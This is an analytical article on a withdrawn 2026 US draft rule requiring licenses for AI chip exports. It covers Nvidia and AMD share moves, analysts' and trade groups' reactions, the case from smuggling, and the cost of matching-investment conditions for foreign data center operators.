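On Monday, March 16, Nvidia and AMD both rose 1.65%, Nvidia to $183.22, according to J2T's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026). The Nasdaq gained 1.2% and the PHLX index 2.0%. Assuming a beta of 1, both companies had an abnormal return of +0.4% against the Nasdaq and about −0.4% against the PHLX index. Assuming a beta of 2.02 against the Nasdaq, Nvidia's abnormal return was −0.8%. None of these abnormal returns is distinguishable from zero.

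Monday's rebound also had other possible causes. Oil fell 5.4% on hopes that several countries would escort ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and Briefing.com's *Stocks rebound on oil retreat ahead of FOMC decision* (2026) credited that drop for the broad recovery. Monday was also the first day of GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. Chief executive Jensen Huang said he now saw at least $1 trillion of purchase orders for Blackwell and Rubin chips by 2027. A year earlier he had seen $500 billion by 2026.

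Most of Nvidia's gain came before Huang's speech, although J2T attributed the gain to it. The shares opened at $182.97, 1.5% above Friday's close, according to Stock Alarm. The speech began at 11 am in California, or 2 pm in New York. Nvidia reached $188.88 at some point during the day but closed only 25 cents above its opening price. The opening gain could reflect cheaper oil, hopes for the conference or relief about the draft. The general recovery is the simplest explanation, since AMD gained just as much over the day without a conference of its own.

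Friday's session, before the withdrawal, is a reason for caution about all of these small numbers. The PHLX chip index rose 0.1%, according to Briefing.com's *Stocks reverse early gains as oil prices climb* (2026), while Nvidia's abnormal return against the index was −1.7% and AMD's was −2.3%. Both were larger in magnitude than any abnormal return against that index on March 5 or 6, even though no new report about the draft had come out.

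### Earlier news about chip export rules

Nvidia's shares had moved further on some earlier reports about export rules. Nvidia and AMD both fell more than 4% after Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the US might cap exports to certain countries. But much of that fall should not be attributed to the report, because on the same day ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for chip factories, accidentally published weak results a day early and set off a sell-off across the industry.

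The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell about 2% while the Nasdaq fell 0.4%. With a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −1.2%. This figure probably understates the rule's full effect, because the press had described the main features several days earlier and investors had begun to react then.

The clearest case is from May 7, 2025. Nvidia's shares were down early in the day, jumped late in the session when Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration would scrap the diffusion rule, and closed up more than 3%, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. The Federal Reserve had announced an interest rate decision that afternoon, which may also have moved the shares, but the jump closely followed the Bloomberg report. The shares rose more after the report than over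 the whole day, since they first had to recover their earlier loss. Nvidia was then worth about $2.7 trillion, so a 3% rise was worth roughly $80 billion.

Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of a draft rule's effect because it can fall sharply even on good news. On February 26, 2026, Nvidia fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, after it had reported record quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion and forecast more growth than analysts expected. The Nasdaq fell 1.2% that day. Even with a beta of 2.02, Nvidia's abnormal return was −3.1%, more than twice the largest loss calculated above for March 6.

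### Why the effect may have been small

Suppose that the draft did lower Nvidia's value a little. The size of the fall depends on how much the rule would have cost the company and on how likely investors thought it was:

fall in share price = change in the probability of the rule × loss in value if it takes effect

Nvidia's share price could fall by the same amount whether investors saw a small chance of a severe rule or a large chance of a mild one. A fall of 1.4%, the highest estimate for Nvidia on March 6, could mean a 14% chance of a rule that would cut the company's value by 10%, or a 70% chance of one that would cut it by 2%.

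Investors had good reason to doubt that the draft would survive. A White House official disowned it on the day it became public, and Commerce did withdraw it eight days later. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration about how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. Investors' doubt could also explain the lack of a relief rally on March 16, since those who never expected the rule had no new reason to buy when Commerce dropped it. Those who expected a revised version had little reason to buy either.

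Alternatively, investors may have taken the rule seriously but expected Washington to grant licenses freely. The administration wanted to promote exports of American AI technology, and Commerce had presented its Middle East agreements, under which Gulf buyers did get their chips, as the model. However, people familiar with the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome. Even a freely granted license can delay a sale by months, which matters because a new generation of chips replaces the old one every year or two.

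The fall would also have been small if Nvidia was selling every chip its suppliers could make. If a license had held up an order from Poland, Nvidia would then have sold the chips to another customer, and its revenue would have stayed about the same. Huang's $1 trillion of orders, compared with revenue of $215.9 billion in the last fiscal year, suggests a long queue. However, he announced the figure ten days after the fall, and some of those orders presumably came from the foreign buyers that the draft would have affected. A shortage also protects a company only while it lasts, and a share price reflects profits many years ahead.

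Of the three explanations, investors' doubt about the draft best fits the jump in Nvidia's shares in May 2025. The diffusion rule had been published and was a week from its compliance date, and the shares rose when investors heard it would be rescinded. They apparently believed that a worldwide licensing system could hurt the company if Washington enforced it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the diffusion rule had hard quotas that the 2026 draft lacked and Nvidia's order book had grown a great deal by 2026.

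## What analysts, chipmakers and trade groups said

Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, objected to the draft because it would tie other countries' access to AI to trade negotiations. Nvidia and AMD did not answer requests for comment from Bloomberg or Reuters. The stock analysts whose views the press reported that week remained optimistic about Nvidia.

### Licenses as leverage in trade disputes

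A license requirement lets Washington decide on each sale. Officials can refuse an application, attach conditions or leave it pending. A rejected applicant has little recourse in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A foreign government whose companies need chips therefore has a reason to give way to Washington in unrelated disputes.

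President Trump had already threatened, in August 2025, to impose tariffs on and restrict chip exports to countries that kept digital services taxes, which fall mainly on large American internet companies. France and the United Kingdom had such taxes. Exporters needed no license in practice to sell accelerators to either country, so Commerce would have had to issue new restrictions to limit those sales. Under the draft rule, officials could have stopped processing license applications for either country without announcing anything.

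The pressure would also have returned with every purchase. Data center operators buy new accelerators every year or two, so a country that settled one dispute to get its chips would have needed approval again for the next generation.

Rasgon's objection is a judgment about policy, and it could be right even if the rule had cost Nvidia nothing. The draft partly supports it, since requiring matching investment is an economic demand and does nothing to keep chips out of the wrong hands. But the draft was withdrawn, so nobody can check whether officials would have held up licenses over taxes or tariffs. They would also have had a reason not to, because buyers who expect such treatment will look for other suppliers.

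Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese commentary published on March 24, also places the draft in the context of trade policy. It describes a "dual-track approach" in which Washington tightens access to advanced chips through tiered reviews while helping American companies sell complete packages of chips, infrastructure and security standards abroad. Commerce had invited proposals for such packages on March 16, three days after it withdrew the draft. The commentary thus treats tiered review as a lasting part of American strategy, although Commerce had already withdrawn the only text that contained it.

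### Ratings, price targets and revenue forecasts

An analyst's target is the price they expect a share to reach within about a year. The average target for Nvidia was around $265 on March 6, according to International Business Times Australia, 49% above that day's closing price. JPMorgan, Raymond James and Citigroup had recently raised their targets to between $265 and $300 because of Nvidia's February results and its comments on new products. Bernstein, Rasgon's firm, had also raised its target. Morgan Stanley had made Nvidia its top choice among chip shares and called the price a "surprisingly good entry point".

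*Why is Nvidia stock falling today?* (Kumar, 2026) likewise reported on March 6 that JPMorgan still recommended the shares, with a price target of $265. Neither article mentions an analyst lowering a rating, price target or revenue forecast because of the draft. But both appeared the day after Bloomberg's report, and analysts often take longer than a day to revise a forecast.

The lack of cuts is weak evidence that analysts thought the draft harmless. A 14% chance of a rule that would reduce Nvidia's value by 10% would have taken less than $4 off a target of $265, and many analysts would not publish a new target for such a small change. Even an analyst who was certain of the 10% loss would have set a target of about $239, still 34% above the market price and easily enough to justify a buy rating.

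Some commentators may also have thought the rule was milder than reported. Kumar wrote of "carve-outs for close allies", but the exemptions that Bloomberg and Reuters described were for small orders.

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter from January 26 to April 26 beat its own forecast. In February the company had predicted about $78 billion, plus or minus 2%, not counting any data center sales to China. It reported $81.6 billion, about $2 billion above the top of that range. News of the draft evidently did not cause orders to collapse. The result is only weak evidence of how the rule itself would have affected sales, because it was public for eight days of that quarter and never took effect.

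### What Nvidia and AMD told investors and the press

The companies were silent in March, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had welcomed the end of Biden's diffusion rule in May 2025 as "a great reversal of a wrong policy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). Axios expected chipmakers to welcome a new system if it approved applications quickly and to oppose it if it blocked major sales. Nvidia and AMD also had reasons to stay out of the argument, since both depended on Commerce for licenses to sell to China and the White House had already distanced itself from the draft.

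Nvidia's GTC conference opened on March 16, the first working day after the withdrawal. Joking about the long queues outside, Huang told the audience, "I just want to remind you this is a technology conference." Combs (2026), in *Nvidia GTC*, took the remark as setting the tone for the event, but there is little basis for reading it as a comment on export policy.

The next day Huang took questions from reporters for nearly two hours. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reveals chip sales in China* (2026) covers the restart of H200 production for Chinese customers, the risk of a war over Taiwan and the company's expected orders, but not the draft rule. Huang came closest to the subject in a remark reported in Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026), when he said that Trump wanted Nvidia to "compete worldwide and not concede those markets unnecessarily". That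 could be used to argue against worldwide licensing, but he was explaining why Nvidia should sell to China.

AMD held its earnings call on May 5. The first seven analysts to speak asked about server processors, supply, profit margins and memory prices. When one of them, Thomas O'Malley of Barclays, asked what might limit growth in 2027, chief executive Lisa Su named tight supplies, data center construction and electricity, and did not mention export licenses (AMD, 2026). She also said customers' forecasts for AMD's next accelerators had risen above the company's initial plans. AMD's two largest announced customers for them, OpenAI and Meta, are American companies, and the draft would have affected their orders only for chips sent abroad.

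The companies discussed export rules at greater length in the risk sections of their official filings. US-listed companies must use these sections to describe what could harm their business, and a thorough list also helps protect them if shareholders sue. The lists therefore show where a company is exposed, but they are a much weaker guide to how likely it thinks each risk is.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), prepared before the draft became public, covered most of what the draft contained. It listed a possible new worldwide license requirement, mandatory chip tracking, and licenses with "financial or economic requirements" that customers might be unable or unwilling to meet. Nvidia also argued that a proposal can do damage without becoming law, citing bills in Congress that would have required special features in its chips. Chinese officials then publicly questioned whether the H20,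 a chip Nvidia had designed for China, contained hidden weaknesses, which discouraged customers from buying it.

In May Nvidia repeated nearly all of this wording and still described the scope, timing and requirements of a replacement rule as uncertain. It added a warning about a bill on remote access to chips through cloud services, but nothing about the March draft. In its quarterly filing that spring, AMD similarly warned that rules to replace Biden's might require new licenses and delay shipments, and that unpredictable licensing makes shipments harder to forecast. It did not name the draft either. Both companies seem to have treated the draft as another version of a risk they had disclosed since 2025.

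Nvidia's and AMD's filings show how much a sudden license requirement can cost. In April 2025, the US government began requiring licenses to sell Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and AMD took a charge of about $440 million. The government later granted some licenses, but Nvidia had sold only about $60 million of H20 chips under them by the end of January 2026.

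The draft would probably have caused smaller write-offs. Nvidia had made the H20 for one market and had few other buyers for it, but it could have sold delayed GB300s to other customers. The H20 figures are better evidence for another of Nvidia's claims, that a license does not guarantee a sale, though the Chinese government was partly responsible because it discouraged companies from buying the chips.

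### The trade groups

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main lobby group of American chip companies, appears to have published no statement on the draft, and Axios quoted no trade group or large cloud company in its report. The SIA had criticized the Biden rule on the day it came out, when SIA president John Neuffer said he was "deeply disappointed" (*SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls*, 2025). Three months later the group asked BIS to "rethink" that rule, arguing that such complicated and far-reaching controls would harm the American industry's long-term competitiveness (Export Compliance Daily, *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

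Lobby groups would presumably have raised the same objection to a worldwide license requirement that also covered allies. But the Biden rule was an official text with a comment period, while the 2026 draft was a leak that the administration partly disowned within a day. Lobby groups had little to gain by publicly attacking a draft they could still hope to change in private.

On March 2, three days before the draft became public, the SIA took a position on a related bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require security features in advanced chips. In DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, Neuffer says that SIA members strongly oppose the illegal diversion of their chips but cannot support "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that are untested and may not be feasible. The SIA might also have objected to the monitoring and anti-cluster software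 that the draft required for exempt small orders, although software is easier to change than a chip.

### Licensing as a way to detect smuggling

The best argument for worldwide licensing is that it would show the US government where the chips go. In March 2026 a company in Singapore or Malaysia could buy thousands of accelerators without applying for a US license. If it then sent them to China, BIS might have had no record of the original sale to investigate.

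Under the draft, BIS would have known who was buying a large order, and what the buyer's business was, before the chips left the seller. Officials could have asked whether a small company had the customers, building and electricity for so much equipment. They could later have visited the site to check that the chips were there, and refused the next application if they were not. A worldwide requirement would also have made it harder for smugglers to move to countries that had no controls yet.

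Chipmakers disputed that there was much diversion to detect. In March 2025, when Singapore arrested several people on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips, Huang reportedly told Congress that there was no evidence of diversion to China. A year later, Nvidia's annual report still referred to "unsubstantiated and untrue" reports of diversion. In May 2026 the company added that it helps the authorities with cases of attempted diversion. It also said that it has no physical control of its products after a sale and must rely on checks by its customers and partners.

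Huang reversed his denial on December 1, 2026, during a congressional hearing that lasted nearly 12 hours. The hearing was closed, so the public account comes from the participants. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) contrasted that statement with years of earlier denials.

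Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after putting the company on an internal block list. Bloomberg had linked Megaspeed to a data center campus in China that held smuggled Nvidia chips. Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips.

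If the $800 million figure is right, it weakens the case for letting the seller do the checks. Under a license requirement, officials with no financial stake in those sales would have reviewed them, and might still have approved them.

Chipmakers also argue that, whether or not chips are smuggled, licensing slows down every honest buyer and drives some to competitors. Nvidia warned in its annual report that it could lose a sale before officials decide on the license, and that customers may turn to suppliers in China, Europe or Israel. Smugglers can also lie on an application or buy through a company with a clean record. Sellers already know a good deal about the largest projects. Su said in May that AMD could see which data centers would receive the accelerators it planned to deliver in 2027, though knowing the planned site does not confirm that the chips stay there.

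The smuggling argument for the draft is strong for mid-sized orders in countries where traders resell chips to China, but weak for a German or Japanese operator with a well-known data center. It doesn't support the matching investment requirement, which would have applied to sites with more than 200,000 GB300s, because those are among the hardest places to remove chips from unnoticed. BIS later used the argument more narrowly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the agency cited the risk of diversion in November 2026 when it extended license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

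## What the investment condition would have cost foreign data center operators

The added cost to foreign buyers would have depended on how much of their required investment in the United States they recovered. If every country had received the terms Washington gave the United Arab Emirates, buyers who recovered 80 cents on the dollar would have seen their costs rise by 20%. The hardware news site Tom's Hardware warned in March 2026 that those terms would make AI accelerators twice as expensive abroad, but that would be right only if buyers lost the whole investment. Very few companies planned sites large enough for the condition to apply. For most other buyers, the main burden would have been the wait for a license.

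The warning that hardware prices would double appeared in three articles. Anton Shilov gave it first, on the condition that other countries got the same terms. A few days later, Jon Martindale wrote in Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* that the terms had "effectively doubled the price of the hardware" for the UAE. After the draft was withdrawn, Shilov opened Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* by presenting the doubling as an effect of the draft itself on buyers in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. But the draft set no matching ratio, so the doubling assumes that Commerce would have copied the Gulf terms.

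### The Gulf chip deals

The United States and the UAE signed an AI agreement in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Its main project was a 5-gigawatt data center campus there, the largest outside the United States according to the US Department of Commerce (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 was to build it with American partners, including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) gave the plan for 2026 as 200 megawatts. Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a republished Bloomberg report.

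The UAE promised money in return, but accounts differ on how to calculate the amount. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes a commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Bloomberg reported that the UAE would match the value of the chips it received. Shilov and Martindale wrote that it had to match all its spending on AI infrastructure at home, which would be a larger sum because it includes buildings and power equipment.

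Commerce took months to approve the licenses. It approved Microsoft's in September 2025, under safeguards the company called "stringent", according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). By early October, nearly five months after the deal, Commerce had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies with projects in the UAE. A US official told Bloomberg that these licenses came after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount. G42 received none at that point, and some Emirati officials had grown frustrated with the pace.

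G42 had to wait until November 19, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized it and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that the approvals followed months of negotiations, partly about the risk that China would benefit. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* cites the Emirati ambassador as saying that the first chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the deal.

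There is less evidence that Saudi Arabia accepted the same ratio. Alper and Nellis reported that both countries had agreed to invest in the United States, and Shilov wrote in a second article that the dollar-for-dollar condition "reportedly" applied to Saudi Arabia too. The Commerce statement on Humain mentions security and reporting requirements but no investment.

In July 2026 the United States dropped the license requirement for much of the UAE's AI industry but kept the investment commitment. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies such as Amazon and xAI no longer needed licenses for AI chips there. At the same time, the UAE reaffirmed that it would make matching investments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for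 UAE* (2026). G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

### Why matching investment need not double the cost

A foreign operator that puts a billion dollars into a data center in Texas owns a share of a data center in Texas. It can collect rent from the tenants or sell the share later. The cost of the condition is therefore only the part of the money that the operator does not get back:

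effective cost = C × (1 + m × (1 − v))

An operator spends C at home and invests m dollars in the United States for each of those dollars, where m is the matching ratio. For each dollar invested in the United States, it recovers a present value of v, discounted at the return it could have earned elsewhere. Its total spending is therefore C + m × C, of which it recovers v × m × C.

With a matching ratio of 1, the cost doubles if v is 0, meaning the American investment is a total loss. If v is 0.8, the cost rises by 20%. If v is 1, the investment is as good as any other the operator could have made, and the condition costs nothing in the long run.

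For an order of 200,000 GB300s, the home spending comes to about $16 billion. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) reviewed purchase orders in August 2026 and found a price of just under $5.0 million per rack, or about $5.68 million installed and connected in an existing building, which is about $79,000 per chip. The 200,000 chips fill 2,778 racks and would cost $15.8 billion at the installed price. A buyer of that size would probably pay somewhat less, because the prices come from small orders.

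| Value recovered per dollar (v) | Effective cost, matching ratio 0.5 | Effective cost, matching ratio 1 | Increase at ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $23.7 billion | $31.6 billion | 100% |
| 0.5 | $19.7 billion | $23.7 billion | 50% |
| 0.8 | $17.4 billion | $18.9 billion | 20% |
| 1 | $15.8 billion | $15.8 billion | 0% |

These figures leave out the building. The brokerage Bernstein put physical infrastructure at $2.5 million per rack for the GB200, the previous generation, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Adding that brings the total for 200,000 chips to about $22.7 billion, although the two estimates may overlap a little. Accounts of the UAE's promise conflict, and matching the cost of the whole data center would take $22.7 billion, compared with $13.9 billion for the racks alone.

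The amounts would also grow with newer chips. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects a data center for the next-generation Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt and hold up to 3,557 racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is about $13 million per rack, including the building, compared with roughly $8 million for the GB300.

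How much an operator would recover depends mostly on whether it finds customers for the American site. Suppose it meets the condition by buying GB300 racks and placing them in rented space in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that the owner of AI servers needs to earn about 24% of their price each year to recover the investment with a normal return, which is $1.36 million a year for a $5.68 million rack. Renting space for the rack costs about $318,000 more a year, according to Data Gravity. If customers use the chips 80% of the time, the operator breaks even at $3.33 per chip-hour, and v is 1.

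If customers use the rack only 60% of the time at the same price, it brings in $1.26 million. After rent, that leaves $0.94 million, or 69% of what the owner needed. So v is 0.69, and the matching condition raises the operator's cost by 31%.

The value of v could also be above 1. Data Gravity gives a list price of about $10.50 an hour for chips of the GB200 class, but adds that customers with long contracts pay far less. An operator that expected such returns might well have invested in the United States without any rule. But an American developer who knows a buyer's deadline for investing can offer it a poor project at a high price, and this would be worse if several governments were looking for American projects at once. A v of 0.8 is therefore only an illustration, and a different deal could turn out much better or worse.

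The condition also costs less if the buyer was going to invest in the United States anyway. The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years in March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, and the White House presented the matching commitment as part of that pledge. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, while installing the full quota of half a million GB300s a year would cost about $39 billion. The UAE could therefore match that spending with money it had already promised, so Martindale's claim that the price doubled is probably least accurate for the UAE, the one country where the condition existed. A German or Japanese operator with no plans to invest in the United States would have had no such pledge to draw on.

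### Raising the money, and who pays

An operator has to pay for an American investment at the start, even if it later proves profitable. Installing 250,000 GB300s at home would require $19.7 billion, and a matching ratio of 1 would raise that to $39.4 billion before either site earned anything. Some operators could not raise the second half. For those that could, if lenders charged one percentage point more because the company had so much debt, the extra interest would be up to $394 million a year.

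The Tom's Hardware warning is more accurate for a buyer with a fixed budget. For each dollar spent on chips at home, the buyer would have to invest another dollar in the United States, so the same budget would buy half as many chips for domestic use. A government that wants its own computing capacity may care more about how many chips it gets than about the return on a site in Texas.

A company just above the threshold would have had the strongest reason to limit its purchases. An operator with 200,000 chips could add 50,000 more for about $3.9 billion. If the match then applied to its whole stock, it would have to invest $19.7 billion in the United States. At a v of 0.8, it would lose $3.9 billion of that investment, which would double the effective cost of the added chips and raise the cost of the whole project by 20%. If Commerce required a match only for the chips above 200,000, the loss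 would be about $0.8 billion. The reports on the draft do not establish which reading is correct, but if the match covered the whole stock, many operators would have stopped at 200,000 chips.

The operator might also pay none of this. The UAE made the investment promise, while Microsoft and Oracle received some of the first licenses. If a government invests through a state fund, the operator's cost stays at C and the public bears any loss. Governments with large state funds could do this fairly easily. Others would have to borrow or cut other spending, and they might try to recover the money by charging the operator fees.

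A government would also lose local taxes, construction jobs and nearby computing power for local companies, none of which appear in the formula. The same money invested in Texas may earn the investor the same return, but most of these other benefits would go to Texas.

### Who would have reached 200,000 chips

Nscale's program for Microsoft, which Bloomberg used for comparison, would have stayed far below the investment threshold in every foreign country. Nscale (2025) planned to supply GB300s at four sites: about 104,000 in Texas, 52,000 in Norway, 23,000 in the United Kingdom and 12,600 in Portugal. The total is 191,600, slightly below the 200,000 in the company's headline. Only 87,600 of the chips would have left the United States, and the largest foreign site would have held about a quarter of the number that triggered the investment condition.

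Microsoft committed about $23 billion to this contract, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). If a program of this size stays below the threshold, the investment condition in March 2026 concerned only a handful of national projects and the biggest cloud companies.

Nscale's Texas campus needs about 240 megawatts for its 104,000 chips. At that rate, a data center at the 200,000-chip threshold would need roughly 460 megawatts. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 87,000 GB300s, well below the threshold, while the finished 5-gigawatt campus could hold more than two million. G42, whose planned share was 100,000 chips a year, would have reached the threshold in two years. Its first license was for 35,000 chips, less than a fifth of the threshold.

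The UAE had thus promised to match spending on far fewer chips than would have triggered the draft's investment requirement. Shilov applied the Gulf terms to the whole world, which assumes that Commerce would also have lowered the threshold or asked for investment in return for smaller licenses. Officials might have done so, since every order above 1,000 chips would have needed their approval, but neither Bloomberg nor Reuters described such a demand in the draft.

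The sites most likely to exceed 200,000 chips in one foreign country belonged to American companies. Martindale named Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI among those affected. *Washington* (2026), an article in the data center trade publication Capacity, also predicted that American cloud companies would need the same licenses abroad as their foreign competitors.

The American companies were already spending heavily on data centers in the United States. If Commerce had counted that spending, they could have met a matching ratio of 1 without investing more, and the condition would have cost only their foreign competitors money. But the draft required host governments to take part in projects of this size, and in the UAE even American companies had received their licenses only after the Emirati government made its investment plans. If Commerce had followed that precedent,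 Germany might have had to invest in the United States before Microsoft could expand in Germany.

The draft reportedly counted chips by owner, but the company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it. Nscale would supply the chips and Microsoft would use them, and the Norwegian site belongs to a joint venture between Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker. A cloud company that rented capacity from several smaller operators might therefore have stayed below the threshold, unless Commerce had also counted the chips it rented.

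### License costs for smaller orders

All three of Nscale's foreign sites would have needed preclearance and a license, because each was to hold more than 1,000 GB300s. The burden on such mid-sized orders comes from paperwork, disclosure, inspections and delay, and has little to do with matching investment.

The paperwork itself is cheap by the official estimate. BIS assumes a license application takes 29.7 minutes to fill in and submit. When it eased the rules for the UAE, it expected about 50 fewer applications a year, for a total saving of $950. This estimate evidently covers the form and very little of the legal work, negotiation and waiting that go with it.

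The cost of disclosure and inspections is harder to estimate. The Emirati ambassador described regular audits, outside checks and active oversight by both governments as part of the UAE deal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its licenses. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many sites, but the same team would take up a much bigger share of the budget for an operator with a single 1,500-chip data center. Some of that operator's customers might also object to foreign officials visiting the building where their data is stored.

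Delay would probably have cost the most. Licenses "can take months to obtain", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, and G42 waited six months from the agreement to its first approval. A hypothetical operator in Poland wants 20,000 GB300s, at an expected installed cost of about $1.58 billion, and has rented space for 278 racks. Its license arrives six months late.

If the chips have not been delivered or paid for, the operator pays rent on empty space, which for six months at Data Gravity's rate is about $44 million, or 3% of the project. If it has already paid for the chips and cannot use them, it also loses $189 million, based on Epoch AI's 24% a year, or 12% for six months. That brings the total to $233 million, about 15% of the project. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives a similar result. It puts the cost of owning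 a GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company, or $202 million for 20,000 chips over six months.

Most operators would have ended up nearer the lower figure, since few would pay in full for chips that the seller could not yet ship. They would still have lost six months of profit, and their chips would have started work six months closer to the release of a faster generation. Some could have avoided the loss by applying early. Capacity noted that buyers already waited months for accelerators. A license review that ran during that wait, or while the data center was being built, might have added no delay. The draft made applying early harder because operators needed preclearance first.

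The value of license-free access in the UAE suggests that these figures are about the right size. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that the July 2026 change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars, according to The Jerusalem Post. At the $2,200 to $11,700 per chip in the Polish example, a six-month wait for the 500,000 chips that Washington had planned to approve each year would cost between $1.1 billion and $5.8 billion.

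A bad delay could therefore have cost nearly as much, relative to project size, as matching investment with a v of 0.8. Delays could also have affected far more companies, because preclearance began at 1,000 chips and the investment condition at 200,000. The Tom's Hardware articles mention preclearance and inspections, but the doubling in their warning came from the investment condition.

### Would buyers have switched suppliers?

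Martindale argued that a country that has to pay extra for American chips, under rules that may change at any time, has a reason to look for another supplier. He conceded that there was no clear alternative to Nvidia for training new models, and that buyers would have to pay in the near term. He saw more choice for inference, the running of a finished model.

The strength of this argument, like the cost, depends on v. If matching investment adds 20% to the cost, a competing chip becomes the better buy once it delivers at least 83% as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's. If the cost really doubled, 50% would be enough. Operators could not have avoided the condition by switching to AMD, because the draft covered its chips as well.

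Washington worried most about competition from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2025, Huawei offered prospective customers in the UAE a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better systems in China, but Bloomberg found that it had made little progress by July. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, maintained that Biden's restrictions had "forced these countries into China's arms". Other Trump officials disagreed, taking the small size of the offer as a sign that Huawei could not supply much.

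The evidence from the UAE supports those officials, at least for the short term. The country had been under American chip restrictions since 2023 and had plenty of money and close business ties with China, yet it negotiated with Washington for years. G42 and Humain both valued access to American chips more than the freedom to buy Chinese ones. G42 promised to cut its ties with Huawei to make way for a partnership with Microsoft, and Humain publicly vowed not to buy Huawei's equipment.

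The US government had also made Huawei's Ascend chips risky to use. When BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule in May 2025, it warned that using these chips anywhere could violate US export controls. A data center operator that ignored the warning would have risked penalties and probably its future licenses for Nvidia chips.

The companies facing the investment condition were the least able to switch, because a few thousand older chips could not replace an order of 200,000 GB300s. An operator that wanted 2,000 chips for inference could have switched more easily. It would have had no duty to invest, but preclearance and a possible wait of months would have given it a reason to switch. Over time, the large buyers might also have changed course, since repeated negotiations with Washington would have given them a reason to fund a competitor's development while still buying from Nvidia.

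## What the press in Vietnam, Korea, Turkey and other countries expected

Most foreign coverage of the draft rule repeated Bloomberg and Reuters reports. The writers who added their own forecasts were in Germany, Britain and China, and they expected slower projects and more dependence on Washington. The risk seems smaller for South Korea, because no buyer in its published plans came near the threshold for the investment condition.

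How much each country stood to lose from the draft rule depended on its access to chips before March 2026. Vietnamese buyers had needed licenses for advanced accelerators since 2023, while buyers in South Korea, Taiwan, Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Turkey and Malaysia needed none in practice. Biden's unenforced diffusion rule would have set quotas for Vietnam, India, Turkey and Malaysia, but not for close allies South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The draft would have applied the same size-based conditions to all of these countries, a clear loss for South Korea and a much smaller change for Vietnam.

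### Vietnam

On February 20, 2026, President Trump said he would tell US agencies to remove Vietnam from a strategic export control list that limits the country's access to advanced American technology. Commerce submitted its draft rule for review six days later. Removal from the list would have loosened controls on Vietnam, but the draft would still have required a license for AI chips.

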